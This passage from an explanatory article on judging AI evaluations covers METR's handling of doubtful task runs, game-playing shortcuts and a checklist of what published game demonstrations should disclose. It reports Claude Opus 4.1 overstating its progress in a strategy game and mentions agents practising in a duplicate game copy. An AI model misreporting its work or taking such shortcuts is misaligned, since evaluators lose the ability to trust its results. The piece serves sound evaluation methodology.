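| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting the runs as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do.

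Games also raise the question of which shortcuts should count. Speedrunners keep separate records for runs with and without glitches, and Rodionov had to stop agents from practising in a second copy of the game. Testers should set the rules before the run begins, because afterwards they know which rule would give the more impressive result.

METR's tasks resemble software projects more closely than games do, so they are the better guide for someone who wants to give a model such a project, though neither can replace a trial on the work itself. Games are easier for outsiders to watch and repeat, and they can test vision and exploration in ways that software tasks rarely do.

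### What a demonstration has to disclose

A finished game counts as evidence only if other people can rule out the less interesting explanations. Proof of the result should come from the game, in the form of a video or a log, because models sometimes misreport their own progress. In AI Village, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had made significant progress in the strategy game Heroes of History when it hadn't got past the start of the tutorial, as Binksmith reports. Beyond that, whoever publishes a run should disclose:

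- **Attempts.** A model with a 5% chance of finishing has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰). One successful video therefore means little without the number of failures.
- **Harness.** Readers need to know what the harness reads from the game's memory, which decisions it makes and what it carries over between turns, ideally from the code itself. With a lot of specialised help, the result belongs to what Hu calls "the engineer-plus-model composite".
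- **Human help.** This includes hints, restarts and prepared lists of choices. It also includes changes to the harness after the model gets stuck, as in Gemini's first run of Pokémon Blue.
- **Cost.** The price, the number of tokens and the total time show whether anyone could afford to repeat the run or use the model this way.
- **Pausing.** If the game waits while the model thinks, the run can't show that the model would keep up with a live auction or a moving robot.
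- **Familiarity.** The publisher should state when the game came out, whether it is a sequel, when the model's training data ended and whether the model could search the web.
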